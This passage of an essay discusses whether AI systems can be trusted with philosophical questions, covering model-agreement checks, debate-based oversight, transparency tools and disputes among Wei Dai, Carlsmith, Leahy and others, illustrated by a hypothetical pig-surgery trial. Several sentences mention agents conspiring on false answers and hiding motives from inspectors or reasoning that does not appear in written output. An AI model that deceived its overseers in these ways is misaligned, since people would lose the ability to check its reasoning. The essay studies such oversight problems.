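A commenter on Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed that people build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and check whether the models keep agreeing with one another and with groups of people given good conditions for thinking. To agree, a model would only have to find another's answer acceptable and not disastrous. Wei Dai replied that people could easily miss an error they didn't know to test for, and that the models might all fail on a class of philosophical problems nobody had yet discovered.

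Developers could make shared errors less likely by training systems on different traditions and with different rules for forming beliefs. If a system trained mainly on Buddhist texts and one trained mainly on economics both objected to the valve trial, their agreement would be better evidence than agreement between two chatbots trained on much the same text. In the debate experiments, panels of different models corrected more of their mistakes than panels of copies of one model did.

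Systems without goals will not conspire to give the same false answer, which is a worry with agents. But several systems that predict human writing are likely to reproduce the same human mistakes, even if none of them has goals.

### Looking at how a system reasons

Carlsmith would combine several methods to get AIs to do philosophy as humans would want on reflection. Each has a weakness:

- Developers can train AIs on excellent human philosophy and on related skills, such as the calibration of good forecasters. But somebody has to decide which philosophy is excellent.
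- The best human philosophers can evaluate work that they could not have produced themselves. As with the ladder, this helps only while they can still recognise good work.
- Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs, could go beyond what unaided people can judge. In experiments, though, it has worked less well as the stronger system improved.
- Researchers can let AIs reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and observe where they end up. This would reveal where reflection leads but not whether it leads to the truth.
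- Transparency tools can help people examine the reasoning itself, without looking at the conclusion.

He would also use AIs to help with all of this, which is only as safe as the AIs that help.

Transparency is especially attractive in philosophy because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Suppose two models both judge the valve trial to be wrong. Tools that read their internal states show that the first model's verdict depends on the pigs' pain and on whether the results will apply to people, while the second's depends on the words "animal experiment" and reverses when the surgeons write "porcine study" instead. The committee can discount the second model's verdict without knowing whether the trial is wrong.

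Tools for inspecting a model's internal processing would have to be accurate. Reading its written reasoning is not enough, because a model can represent something about its situation without this appearing in what it writes. The tools are also better suited to finding bad reasoning than to certifying good reasoning. Everyone agrees that a change of label should not affect a model's conclusion, so the tools would reveal a clear fault if they showed that it did. But if they showed that a model gave intuitions twice as much weight as simplicity, philosophers would disagree about whether that was a fault.

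With an agent, inspectors also have to look for motives that it may have reasons to hide. This is easier with a bare predictor, but a predictor may have no settled way of reasoning to inspect. If it can continue a farmer's essay and a campaigner's essay equally well, seeing how it produced one answer gives little assurance about the next. Carlsmith's experiments on reflection would also be harder to run on a system that never adopts principles it could later revise.

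### Whether anyone knows what good philosophy is

All these checks would be easier to design if people knew what makes philosophical reasoning good, but Wei Dai thinks they know far too little about this. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* contrasts philosophy with other subjects. Logic and set theory provide a formal account of mathematics, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for predicting data that favours the shortest programs that could have produced them. Both accounts are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing like them. If philosophy were just another science, as Williamson thinks, this lack would need explaining.

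Wei Dai's doubt applies directly to the ladder. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he considers training a model to evaluate arguments and then searching for the arguments it rates most highly. He says this might work, but that it leaves out how philosophers come up with ideas, for which there is little training data, and how past arguments change the way they think, which nobody can observe. He does not see how anyone could be confident, without understanding philosophy better, that leaving these out would not end in disaster.

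Bentham's Bulldog argues that this asks too much. People know many things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after moving beyond the visible universe, and that the universe did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution did not select people for getting such questions right, and few have a theory of how they do it. Similarly, in mathematics, Euclid proved theorems some two thousand years before logicians formalised proof, but his readers could check each step and agree about it. The blogger's simplest examples are also things that almost everyone already believes, so nobody needs a machine's help with them.

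Connor Leahy, who was building an AI company at the time, made a different objection in the comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He thought the concept of metaphilosophy was hopelessly broad and that there might be no right way to do philosophy. He also thought people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, so good philosophy needs regular feedback from reality, which he expected to get from building institutions and technology. When Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify, Leahy answered that acting in the world had taught him more about practical decisions and his own values than reading and thinking could have in the same time.

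This advice is good for someone whose theories never meet a practical problem. A hospital that changed its rules on animal research could learn a lot about the harm to patients and what its staff could live with, but not whether the pigs had been wronged. Another commenter pointed out that delegation becomes harder to justify if there is no right way to do philosophy. People would first have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse, since a more intelligent machine could not discover that for them as a matter of fact.

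Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably requires getting many philosophical questions right, but denies that people must settle them, or even know how they would settle them, before relying on AI. He says that people make philosophical mistakes all the time and life usually goes on, and he worries most about mistakes that become permanent. He would first build AIs that are safe and follow instructions, then use them to work on the harder questions. Wei Dai would prefer to have a group of the best philosophers and AI researchers think in good conditions without time pressure. They could choose to delegate to other reasoning processes.

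If people can reverse a decision, they need less confidence in the machine that recommended it. Sparrow and Flenady compare trust in machines to judge-made law, in which later judges can overturn a badly reasoned ruling. A committee could likewise suspend the valve trial for a year because of a machine's argument and resume it if someone found a flaw in the argument, although some patients might die in the meantime. But after years of accepting verdicts they had not checked, the committee's members might no longer have the skill to find such flaws.
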